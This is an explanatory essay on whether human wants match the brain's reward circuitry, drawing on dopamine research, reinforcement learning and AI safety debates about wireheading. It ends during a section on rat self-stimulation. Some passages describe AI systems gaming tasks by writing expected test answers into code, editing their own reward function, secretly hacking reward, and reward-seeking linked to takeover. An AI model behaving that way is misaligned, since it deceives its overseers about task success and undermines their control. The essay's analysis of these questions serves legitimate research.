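# Whether humans are aligned with their own reward circuitry

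## How the brain's reward system shapes what people want

The brain's reward system is a set of innate circuits that respond to some events as good and to others as bad, and whose responses train later behaviour. A hungry baby, for example, doesn't need to be taught that milk is good. Through years of experience built on such reactions, people come to want things that the circuits cannot recognise, such as a law degree or a well-kept garden. How closely these later wants match what the circuits reward is an open question. It arises in psychology and neuroscience research on addiction, dieting and pleasure. It also interests AI safety researchers, who train systems with rewards and want to know what those systems will end up pursuing. They speak of "alignment" between a trained system and the criterion used to train it, and the same term can describe how well people's wants match their own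 reward circuitry.

A woman on a diet may love sweets yet walk past the bakery most days without going in. She may also refuse a harmless drug that would give her more pleasure than any cake. Both choices seem to go against her reward circuitry. But if that circuitry also produced her wish to be healthy and her distaste for the drug, then perhaps she is doing what it trained her to do. Deciding between these descriptions requires knowing something about how rewards change the brain.

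### Reward, prediction and learned value

Most of the reward circuitry lies deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus (a small region that monitors bodily states such as hunger) and in the brainstem below it. The dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine, are at the top of the brainstem. Their fibres run forward to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure involved in motivation and choice, whose lower part includes the nucleus accumbens. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives reasons to think that these neurons matter to reward. For example, amphetamine and cocaine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it, and animals given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food.

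An innate drive, or primary reward, is something the circuitry rewards without any earlier learning, such as eating when hungry. The same cake is worth less after a large dinner. The reward signal is the brain activity that does the reinforcing, as distinct from the cake that triggers it. Learned value is how good a thing or a plan has come to seem to someone as a result of past rewards. The person feels it as a pull towards the thing, and can feel that pull without getting much pleasure from having it, as in addiction.

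A cue can reliably precede a reward without gaining much value. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed this in a 1960s experiment, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts. After a rat has learned that a light means food, the experimenter switches on a sound together with the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though it comes before the food every time. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that learning requires surprise, and the light already fully predicted the food.

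In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into a learning rule, temporal-difference learning, which has since trained programs to play backgammon and chess. It has two lines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the learned value of s, an estimate of all the reward still to come from there. The reward received on the way from s to s′ is r. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The prediction error δ is the reward the learner received, plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before. The second line adds a fraction of that error to the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets the size of that fraction.

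Suppose the dieter, long before her diet, tries a new kind of sweet. Eating it is worth 10, in arbitrary units. Here s is the sight of the sweet, α is 0.5, and V(s′) is 0 because nothing of interest follows the eating.

| Sweet | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Fourth | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

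The sweet is worth 10 every time, but the prediction error halves with each one, and the sight of the sweet ends up with almost the full value of eating it. If the shop had sold out before the fourth sweet, the error would have been −8.75 and the value of the sight would have dropped to 4.375.

The term γV(s′) lets the rule give value to things that lead to reward but aren't rewarding themselves. Suppose that after the third sweet she notices the bakery's sign for the first time, one step before she sees the sweets. The sign provides no food, so r is 0. But it leads to a situation worth 8.75, and with γ at 0.9 the error at the sign is 0.9 × 8.75, or about 7.9, which immediately gives the sign a value of about 3.9. Over longer chains, the same process can lead a person to want money, an invitation or a free afternoon, none of which the reward circuitry responds to at birth.

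### What dopamine neurons signal

Temporal-difference learning was an engineering method inspired by animal behaviour, with no known counterpart in the brain until Schultz and colleagues described one in a 1997 paper. Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received a little fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. At the start of training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. Several days later, when the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment when the juice should have arrived.

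In the table, juice that nothing predicts gives a large positive error, juice that the light fully predicts gives an error of zero, and missing juice gives a negative one. Schultz and colleagues therefore proposed that the neurons' firing tracks δ, the difference between the reward and the prediction, rather than reward alone. The match was striking but incomplete, because each type of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. To get the timing of the dip right, the model also had to represent the light as a series of separate moments, each with its own learned weight, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

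The idea took time to win acceptance. Read Montague, one of the three authors, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected an earlier paper on the primate work seven times before it appeared in 1996. Since then, other laboratories have found the same pattern in several species and with several recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa rank it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats and used light to switch on dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the cue that would otherwise have stayed blocked, as one would expect if a burst of dopamine has the same effect on learning as a surprise.

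Even so, the account is now disputed, most directly by Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. On the standard view, an animal learns forwards, from a cue to what will probably follow it. Jeong and colleagues proposed that it learns backwards. When something important happens, the animal searches its memory for whatever preceded it more often than chance would allow, and dopamine signals that the event's causes are worth learning. The two accounts predict much the same dopamine activity in most experiments, which may be why nobody had told them apart. The team therefore designed eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where the prediction-error account has its strongest support.

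In the simplest test, whose result is also the hardest to explain away, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine tracks prediction error, the first drops should produce the largest response because they are the least expected. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not slowly discovering that they liked sugar. In another test, one cue came before a second cue, which came before the reward, and the experimenters suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning, in its usual form, implies that the mice should then have failed to learn, but every mouse learned. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can take many forms, depending on how the animal is assumed to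 divide time into situations, and that they could not rule out every version.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of cue and reward. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. They argue that the retrospective model does not fit this result, while temporal-difference learning does, provided that it represents the time between trials suitably. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published alongside the paper, interpreted the result as reaffirming the prediction-error account.

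In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls the conclusion premature because mice may lump together two cues that lead to the same reward. If they do, each announced extra reward would help keep the old association alive. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Jeong's paper, reports that mice needed fewer pairings to learn when rewards were further apart, which a fixed α does not predict. Mice with a minute between trials needed about 94 pairings of a tone with sugar before they began to lick at the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed about nine. Total training time was roughly equal, so nine-tenths of the first group's pairings had in effect taught them nothing extra. The worked example above fixed α at 0.5, but in these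 mice it grew in proportion to the time between rewards. This scaling follows from the retrospective model. Temporal-difference models leave the learning rate as a free number, so they could be adjusted to fit the result, but they gave no reason to expect it.

Some dopamine signals seem to carry no reward value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the rearmost part of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved and hardly responded to reward. The rise shrank as each movement became the predictable response to its sound, grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound, and did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than usual. When the researchers triggered this dopamine artificially at the moment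 of choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice later in the session, but they showed no liking for a place where they had received the same stimulation. The signal strengthens whatever the animal has just done, but it can't teach the animal what is worth doing. A simulated learner with only this signal kept choosing at random, while one that also had reward prediction errors learned the task faster than one with reward prediction errors alone.

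If people have the same arrangement, some of the dieter's daily habits, such as eating a biscuit with her four o'clock coffee, may have started because of reward years ago but persist now because she has repeated them so many times. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that habits in general work this way.

Dopamine appears to track errors in predicting neutral events as well as rewards, even in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the reward account is best supported. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral cues, one after the other, with no food involved. The dopamine response in the nucleus accumbens faded faster for the second cue of each pair than for the first, as if the second cue had become less surprising. The response came back when the experimenters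 reversed the order.

Researchers disagree about how much the theory needs to change. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call its original form "probably too simple" and set out to refine it. The neuroscience news outlet The Transmitter reports that others, such as Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt University, doubt more of it. Schultz told the outlet that he found the new studies interesting and wanted to encourage them. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or to drop it.

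It is hard to judge whether people are aligned with their reward circuitry because no one can confidently identify one brain signal as the reward. In the 1997 account, dopamine signals δ, the error in predicting reward, and Schultz and colleagues assumed that the neurons receive some measure of r, the reward itself, from elsewhere. A woman who fully expects a sweet gets the whole reward with hardly any dopamine response to eating it, so seeking the most reward would already lead to different behavior from seeking the most dopamine. Newer findings further distinguish dopamine from reward, since some dopamine seems to signal causes, movements, or simply surprise. Popular talk of "chasing dopamine" ignores these distinctions. Both camps still accept that some events are rewarding without any learning, and that when they occur the brain changes how the animal responds to whatever came before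 them. This is enough to ask about alignment, but not enough to measure how much reward a person has passed up.

### Byrnes's two-part model

If dopamine is mostly downstream of the reward, the next question is what lies upstream. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, proposes an answer in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. It is his own synthesis of the neuroscience, and parts of it are conjecture.

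Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. He thinks more than 90 per cent of it by volume does, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and he calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. Their output is useless early in life, but through experience they learn to understand the world and plan. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds specific instructions that evolution built into the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or producing a feeling of hunger and starting to reward the cortex for finding food when underfed. It also sends the reward signals from which the Learning Subsystem learns. On this account, people and squirrels have broadly similar learning machinery, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brainstems reward it.

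The steering part has its own senses, which can detect a looming shape or a sweet taste, but it has no concept of debt, popularity or a diet. Yet people feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, and shame surely involves innate circuitry, so that circuitry must somehow respond to things it has no concept of. Byrnes's explanation, according to an article in Asterisk, is that the brain has a set of learned predictors, possibly hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from the learned concepts and is trained by what the steering part does next, so it comes to predict whether a thought will lead to one innate reaction, such as crying, eating or fleeing. The steering part receives only these predictions, which it can act on without any concept of a colleague.

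In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that if the innate circuits receive a forecast such as "this plan leads to eating" and weigh it against how hungry the body is, then the reward depends partly on what a person believes. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment and the learner makes predictions. Here the learner's predictions also help determine the reward, so a change in how a dieter thinks about a cake could change how rewarding the thought of it is.

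The same essay may help explain why she would refuse the drug. A child learns early that sweets predict a certain reward. Much later she learns that a certain signal in her brain predicts it too. But the sweets already fully predict the reward, so there is no prediction error and the signal gains no value of its own, like the blocked sound in Kamin's experiment. Byrnes does not think this argument settles the matter, because the feeling of reward may still get some credit whenever a person happens to be thinking about it. He suspects that nearly everyone wants that feeling to some degree, along with many other things. But the argument does show that a learner trained by reward need not end up wanting reward itself.

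Byrnes holds that the brain always picks the most desirable of the plans it is considering, so if the woman on the diet walks past the bakery, she must have thought about walking past in a way that made it the most desirable plan. He says this is nearly true by definition. Her restraint therefore cannot count as evidence for or against alignment until someone specifies, independently of what she chose, what her reward circuitry favours.

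According to the Asterisk article, the theory is far from validated in its details. The article cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would make sense if evolution had built many specific instructions into those regions, although other explanations are easy to imagine. Experiments that traced particular social drives in mice, including loneliness, to particular circuits in the hypothalamus are perhaps stronger evidence. They support the idea of an innate part that rewards specific things, but the Thought Assessors remain a hypothesis.

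### Fitness and reward

Discussions of whether people are aligned with their reward circuitry often confuse reward with fitness, meaning success in passing on genes. Evolution shaped the circuitry according to fitness but could not use fitness itself as the reward, because, as the Asterisk article points out, an animal that had to learn from dying or failing to mate would learn too late. Evolution instead built in rewards for things that tended to help, including food, warmth, play, exploration and company. A couple who use contraception, or a man who eats sweets until they damage his health, may be acting against fitness while doing exactly what their circuitry reinforces. Such behavior is therefore no evidence that people defeat their own reward circuitry. People who would copy human drives into AI need to understand reward in particular, because they would be writing the reward circuitry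 themselves and would have to predict which wants it produces. If people reliably come to want what their innate drives reward, a faithful copy of those drives might give a machine human kindness. If they do not, even a perfect copy could leave the machine wanting something else.

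## What it would mean for people to be aligned with their reward circuitry

People could match their reward circuitry in several ways, and writers who disagree about whether they do have often meant different things by a match. AI safety researchers call this kind of match inner alignment. The circuitry has no stated purpose, so somebody has to decide what would count as a match. Writers have given at least four answers, most of them unnamed.

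### Four standards

By the signal standard, a person is aligned if she seeks the reward signal itself. Food, friends and work then matter to her only as ways of producing the signal, and she would give them up for a better way to produce it. The best way might be wireheading, which means triggering the signal directly, for example with an electrode.

By the prediction standard, she is aligned if her learned values are accurate, so that how good a plan seems to her matches the reward it would bring. Byrnes defines inner alignment in this way in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. In the notation of the learning rule, the standard requires, for every plan she might consider,

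V(plan) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards she would receive at successive steps if she carried out the plan, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over the ways things might turn out. She need never think about reward. It is enough that, whatever she tries, her prediction errors average out to zero.

A person is aligned by the objects standard if she pursues the kinds of things that set off reward while she was learning, such as sweets, company and praise. She is aligned by the pleasure standard if she pursues what she enjoys once she has it, which may differ from what she feels drawn to.

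Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, gives an example that helps separate these. Suppose a girl's brain has one crude sugar circuit, which activates when she is hungry and her taste buds send the right signal. Throughout her childhood only lollipops set it off, so she comes to love licking lollipops. If the only trigger had been chocolate, or an electric current applied to her taste buds, she would have come to love that instead.

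Suppose the girl, now grown up and hungry, chooses a lollipop over both a kind of chocolate she has never tasted, which would activate the circuit twice as strongly, and a harmless device that would activate it directly, ten times as strongly.

| Standard | Is she aligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | No | The device would give her far more of the signal |
| Prediction | No | She is right about the lollipop but undervalues the chocolate and the device |
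| Objects | Yes | Lollipops are what set off reward while she was learning |
| Pleasure | Cannot tell | It depends on which of the three she would enjoy most |

The prediction standard also applies after a large dinner, when the circuit no longer responds to sugar. If a lollipop still looks as good to her as before, her learned value is wrong. People's values seem to adjust somewhat to the state of their bodies. Byrnes points out that when someone is very nauseous, even the idea of cake becomes slightly unpleasant.

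The objects standard is the hardest of the four to pin down, though it looks like the most natural. The girl's childhood fits a love of lollipops, sugar, sweet tastes, or things on sticks equally well. Turner makes the same point about artificial learners. If a program is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Byrnes gives the example of a learner punished for lying, which may learn only not to get caught. A woman who has switched from lollipops to chocolate is misaligned if the rewarded kind of thing is "lollipops", but aligned if it is "sugar". If it is "whatever produces reward", the objects standard becomes the signal standard. Anyone who uses the objects standard therefore has to choose the description beforehand.

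### Turner and Collman

In 2022 Quintin Pope, who was developing a theory of human values with Turner, wrote in an online discussion that people are plainly misaligned with the reward circuitry evolution gave them, because they do not wirehead. Turner defended the claim in a long exchange with Joe Collman. He wrote that some people are hedonists but many are not, and that anyone who doesn't want to wirehead is not trying to optimise the objective their reward circuitry encodes. So something else must guide their decisions.

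Collman thought this far too narrow, since it seemed to count only hedonists as aligned. He also doubted that there was any objective for people to be misaligned with. Engineers build a reinforcement learning system to steer towards outcomes with a high total reward, but nobody built the brain that way. Evolution kept the reward signals that led to more offspring given how animals actually respond to them. It might have kept different signals if animals had tried to maximise them. Sweetness may be rewarding because that got our ancestors to eat enough fruit, but getting as much sweetness as possible might not have done them any good. Collman concluded that the objective the circuitry encodes is just whatever behaviour it tends to produce.

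Turner replied, using the lollipop example, that on Collman's definition the same sugar circuit would encode licking lollipops in one child, eating chocolate in another and a taste for electric current in a third. He preferred to say that it encodes the same objective in all of them, which is to maximise its own activity. He also rejected Collman's request for a crisp definition of human reward. He argued that the brain evidently has innate machinery that reinforces some behaviours over others, and that it doesn't matter whether this machinery produces a single number or many separate signals. If it did matter, engineers could get rid of inner misalignment simply by giving their systems several kinds of feedback, which he considered absurd.

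Collman also considered whether people might still maximise reward in the moment. On this view, a man stays at work instead of going out because the thought of working is more rewarding just then, and he declines to wirehead because the thought of it puts him off. But Collman could find no way to measure this in-the-moment reward except by looking at what the man did. Had he gone out, going out would have counted as more rewarding, so the view doesn't explain why he stayed at work. Byrnes's claim that the brain always picks the most desirable plan has the same weakness.

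Turner seems right about how the circuitry works, and right that Collman's definition is useless as a standard. If the objective is whatever behaviour the circuitry produces, then everyone is necessarily perfectly aligned, whether heroin addict or monk. But Collman seems right that the circuitry has no built-in objective. An observer can work out which behaviour would keep a circuit as active as possible, but that doesn't make activity the circuit's purpose, just as constant ringing isn't a smoke alarm's purpose.

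Turner makes a similar point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022. He argues that reward is best understood as building habits of thought into a learner, and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement of what the learner ought to achieve. This view is hard to reconcile with saying that a person who ignores the reward signal has failed to pursue the objective her circuitry encodes. It leaves only the factual part of Turner's claim in the exchange, that many people do not aim at their own reward signal. Those people are misaligned by the signal standard, but the exchange gives no strong reason to adopt that standard over the other three. Collman ended by suggesting that the disagreement might come down to whether "inner alignment failure" was a good description, and Turner sent him a fuller argument in private.

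### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Turner's test treats wanting to wirehead as a yes-or-no matter, while Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive from a strong one. Someone with the weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, whereas someone with the strong drive would do anything to get it. In people, Byrnes roughly equates these drives with the desire to feel good, though he notes that the two are not quite the same. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

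In Byrnes's explanation, a person can want something only if they have a concept of it and credit assignment has given that concept some value. Credit assignment is the process that determines which thoughts and actions gain value when a reward arrives. A medieval farmer had no concept of a reward signal in his brain, so he could not have wanted one, but he did have a concept of feeling good. To a first approximation, Byrnes says, whatever a person is thinking about when the reward arrives gets the credit. Occasionally that is the good feeling itself, which produces the weak drive, but much more often it is something like the food or the friend they are eating with. Once anything besides the feeling has gained value, the person also cares about that thing, which rules out the strong drive.

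This last step is quick because the definition of a strong drive is so demanding. By this definition, a father who would sell his house for cocaine but would not sell his daughter lacks a strong drive, yet it would be odd to call his drive weak. Byrnes's argument shows that a learner like us will nearly always want something besides reward, but not how strongly the learner will want it when it conflicts with reward.

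### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes points out an awkward consequence of his own definition of inner alignment, the prediction standard. A learner apparently cannot be inner-aligned and also avoid wireheading. If its values became perfectly accurate, every plan would seem exactly as good as the reward it would bring, so a plan to wirehead would seem extremely good and the learner would carry it out. A learner whose values never become accurate can avoid this, but it is misaligned by definition.

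People are clearly in the second position. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident it would give him very intense feelings, he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. Credit assignment responds strongly to experiencing the drug and hardly at all to reading neuroscience papers about it, which is why people can become addicted by using cocaine but not by reading about it. By the prediction standard, everyone who has never tried cocaine and feels no pull towards it is misaligned with their reward circuitry, and a few doses would bring them closer to a kind of alignment that most people would not want.

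Predictions can also fail in more ordinary ways, as when people credit a feeling to the wrong cause. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had fallen in love, then found out later that evening that she was coming down with flu. Superstitions are another example. The prediction standard puts these mistakes about cause in the same class as indifference to cocaine, although nobody would say that a person who makes them has risen above their reward circuitry.

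For AI, Byrnes avoids the dilemma by giving up accuracy as the goal. Each time the system's values change, he would ask whether the change brings them closer to what its designers intended. He would want to prevent a change that made the system place a higher value on secretly hacking its own reward, even though the change would improve its predictions and therefore its inner alignment. This approach doesn't work for people, because they have no designer and evolution has no intentions. Someone could instead judge changes in a person's values by the values she already has. By that standard she is right to stay away from cocaine, but the standard tests whether she is aligned with herself rather than with her reward circuitry.

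The other half of the dilemma is less certain because it depends on how far ahead the prediction runs. Suppose an electrode gives its owner 100 units of reward a day but makes him stop eating, so he dies within a month. He collects about 3,000 units. An ordinary life at 10 units a day provides as much in ten months and then continues for decades. If future reward is discounted only a little, a person with perfectly accurate values would refuse the electrode, and so would someone who cared only about the reward signal. A safe device that lasted a lifetime would remove this reason for refusing. The time scale also matters for AI. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes systems that seek reward over a whole training episode from those that seek only the return on a single action, and suggests that the latter may be less likely to try to take over. "Seeking reward" can therefore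 refer to different motives even within the signal standard, and refusing to wirehead is evidence against it only when wireheading would not sacrifice later reward.

### Whether people optimise reward

In a 2022 essay, Turner uses people to explain why a learner trained by reward usually won't end up pursuing reward. In his example, you go for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as that it will be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, and that you should lift a slice to your mouth if it's in front of you and you're hungry. Very few of these thoughts are about reward. If you had been thinking that the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, that thought would have grown stronger, and over time you might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks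 this happens to some people to some degree, but he argues that in most people other values form first and give them reasons not to wirehead.

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and there are theorems that support this. Turner replies that the theorems assume a learner that has, in effect, explored everything. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world, twenty steps away, is worth 1,000 units of reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An algorithm that passes this value back from step to step until the values stop changing gives the first step a value of 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. If the best thing nearby is a sweet worth 10, the learner sets off to find the drug. People do not learn like this. The value of a drug that someone has never taken does not pass back to the steps that lead to it, and a learner that did try everything once would soon be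 dead. Collman had used much the same point against Turner, arguing that the way people sample possible lives gives no reason to expect them to end up maximising reward.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has been the essay's most persistent critic. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward and do not plan ahead with a model of the world. Branwen objects that this excludes the cases people care about, since humans do plan. The note also makes it unclear whether the essay still applies to its main illustration, people who eat pizza, although Turner said in the original text that he expected its main lessons to hold more generally.

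Branwen adds that a training method that does not plan can produce a learner that does. In an example he takes from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, a simple network must choose left or right and learns to choose left because left is rewarded. If the experimenter then swaps the rewards and stops the training, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely, so it was never pursuing the reward. But a network that has a memory and sees a record of its past rewards chooses wrongly only a few times after a swap, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes sides with no further training. It has learned to follow the reward. Branwen points out that evolution cannot plan either, yet it produced people who plan in order to win at Go.

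This example refutes the inference from "the training method doesn't optimise reward" to "nothing it produces will". It proves less about people, because a Go player who plans to win is pursuing a win. The example doesn't show whether she would accept the feeling of having won in place of winning, which is the point on which the signal and objects standards differ.

Planning doesn't settle the matter, because a planner can use her values in two ways. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, describes an agent with a box that scores outcomes. If the agent predicts the box's output and plans to make that number as large as possible, it will tamper with the box as soon as it can. If it instead plans by using the box to score the futures it imagines, it also scores the future in which it has tampered with the box, and the current box gives that future a low score. Byrnes thinks people are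 closer to the second agent, except that rewards keep changing their box. A woman considering a drug that would make her stop caring about her children judges that future as someone who still cares about them. She may well turn the drug down, even if she correctly predicts that she would be delighted with it afterwards.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, nevertheless sides broadly with Branwen. He thinks people do optimise reward but are bad at it. When they face a large decision, they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems, so a single dreadful image, such as a grieving family, can outweigh many pleasant ones. He expects better reasoners to optimise reward more strictly. Another participant in the discussion replied that the effect couldn't be very strong, because some very rational and capable people do the opposite. Herd's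 averaging might also describe Demski's second agent, since how rewarding an outcome seems today is a learned value and may be a poor forecast of the reward. Still, unlike the appeal to in-the-moment reward, his version makes a prediction that could fail, which is that people who reason better should be more willing to accept an artificial source of reward, at least when it harms nobody they love.

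Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), after language models had become well known for cheating at tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into their code. He argued that these models find unintended ways to appear to have done the task, which is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. He notes that when Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader replied that surely nobody expects AI to care about literal reward, just as nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes.

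In the same essay, Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that a learner starts out with no idea of reward, so there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen until other values are in place. Language models are an exception, because they have read about reward before anyone trains them with it. The argument still seems to hold for children, who come to care about their friends and interests long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. But it applies better to the reward signal than to pleasure, since even a small child knows what it is to feel good.

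One suggestion from the discussion below the essay is to trace the chain of causes that leads to the reward and ask where the agent intervenes. For the girl with the lollipop, sugar touches the tongue, taste nerves fire, the sugar circuit activates, and the reward signal follows. Someone who drinks diet cola intervenes at the tongue, getting the sweetness without the sugar, and hardly anyone would call her a wirehead. An electrode in the brain intervenes at the far end of the chain. People who are happy to fool their taste buds may be unwilling to intervene any later in the chain, and none of the four standards explains by itself where they stop.

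### Values learned from other people

So far both sides have assumed that a person's values come from her own history of reward. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks most of them come from elsewhere. He calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, but he stands by its core.

Millidge thinks the cortex learns mainly by predicting what it will see and hear, including what people will say, much as a language model learns from text. Because people talk constantly about what is fair, shameful or admirable, a child who learns to predict their talk acquires these concepts whether or not anybody rewards her for it. The concepts don't motivate her at first. They come to do so partly through praise and blame, and partly by association, since a word that often appears near "good" and "right" takes on some of their appeal. Millidge thinks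 most propaganda works this way, and that this is also why people who hold one of a political party's opinions tend to adopt the rest, even when the opinions aren't logically connected.

The innate drives are strong when a person is hungry, cold or in danger, but in a rich country they are mostly satisfied and leave a great deal undecided. When no drive is pressing, a person asks what she should do, and her culture has largely supplied the answer. The cortex also sends signals back to the regions that evaluate reward, so on Millidge's account a learned ideal can itself act as a reward. He therefore thinks human values come from a long process of social construction, which the innate drives influenced but did not determine, rather than from a misalignment with the reward circuitry.

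This explains some things that the lollipop story does not, such as why people tend to share their neighbours' values and can change their own after reading a book. The dieter from the bakery probably did not discover the ideal of a slim body through her own rewards, but that ideal may still be within the reach of her reward circuitry. If approval is itself an innate reward, as seems likely, then a value she learned through praise meets the objects standard quite well, because she pursues the kind of thing that brought her approval while she was growing up. The objects standard would fail, however, if Millidge is right that repetition and association can create a value without any reward. The mice whose dopamine strengthened movements regardless of reward come closest to showing this, but a habit of turning left is very different from a moral ideal.

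### What would count against each standard

Collman's objection to in-the-moment reward applies to any account that infers the reward from the choice. Each standard needs its own way to identify the reward before the person chooses.

Turner's definition of a reward optimiser provides a test for the signal standard, which is whether someone reliably chooses the reward without the thing that normally brings it over the thing without the reward. He would call a person a reward optimiser if she chose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any. Asking her about her motives is not enough because, as Turner says of AI systems, different motives can produce the same behaviour, and someone who talks of wanting reward may only mean that they want to do well.

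Turner's guess about a similar choice counts against a pure version of the objects standard. He thinks most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If they simply wanted to have eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. He has not tested this, and he says he does not know how pleasure relates to prediction error in the brain. But if he is right, people who refuse to live for the reward signal may still care more about how an experience feels than about the object that first led them to want it.

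The prediction standard is easier to test because it allows people to be wrong. Researchers can measure how strongly a person is drawn to something, let her have it, and see whether the pull changes with experience. If the pull changes in a consistent direction, her learned value was inaccurate. If it stays far too high after hundreds of disappointing experiences, something other than a lack of information is keeping it there. To test the pleasure standard, researchers need a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on what the person chose, such as her ratings at the time or her facial expressions. They also need to find cases in which people keep choosing things they don't enjoy.

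## Electrodes that stimulate the reward system directly

Since the 1950s, researchers have let animals, and a small number of people, stimulate their own reward circuitry by pressing a pedal or button. This produces the reward without the food, company or success that would normally cause it, so these experiments are the closest thing to a test of wireheading. All the subjects had felt the stimulation before they chose whether to have it again, whereas most people who feel no pull towards cocaine have never tried it.

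### Rats that pressed for current

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect by accident while using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in a rat's brain as it wandered around an open space. The rat kept going back to wherever it had received the last burst, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time when the lever worked and 6 to 21 per cent of the time when it didn't, according to the revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.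 The high percentages don't mean that the rats pressed constantly, because a single press in half a minute was enough for the whole half-minute to count, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted how often rats stepped on a pedal that switched on the current. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening it could look out of. After that, it did so about five times an hour or less. With current, the rate depended heavily on where the tip of the electrode was.

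| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Upper brainstem | Up to 7,000 |

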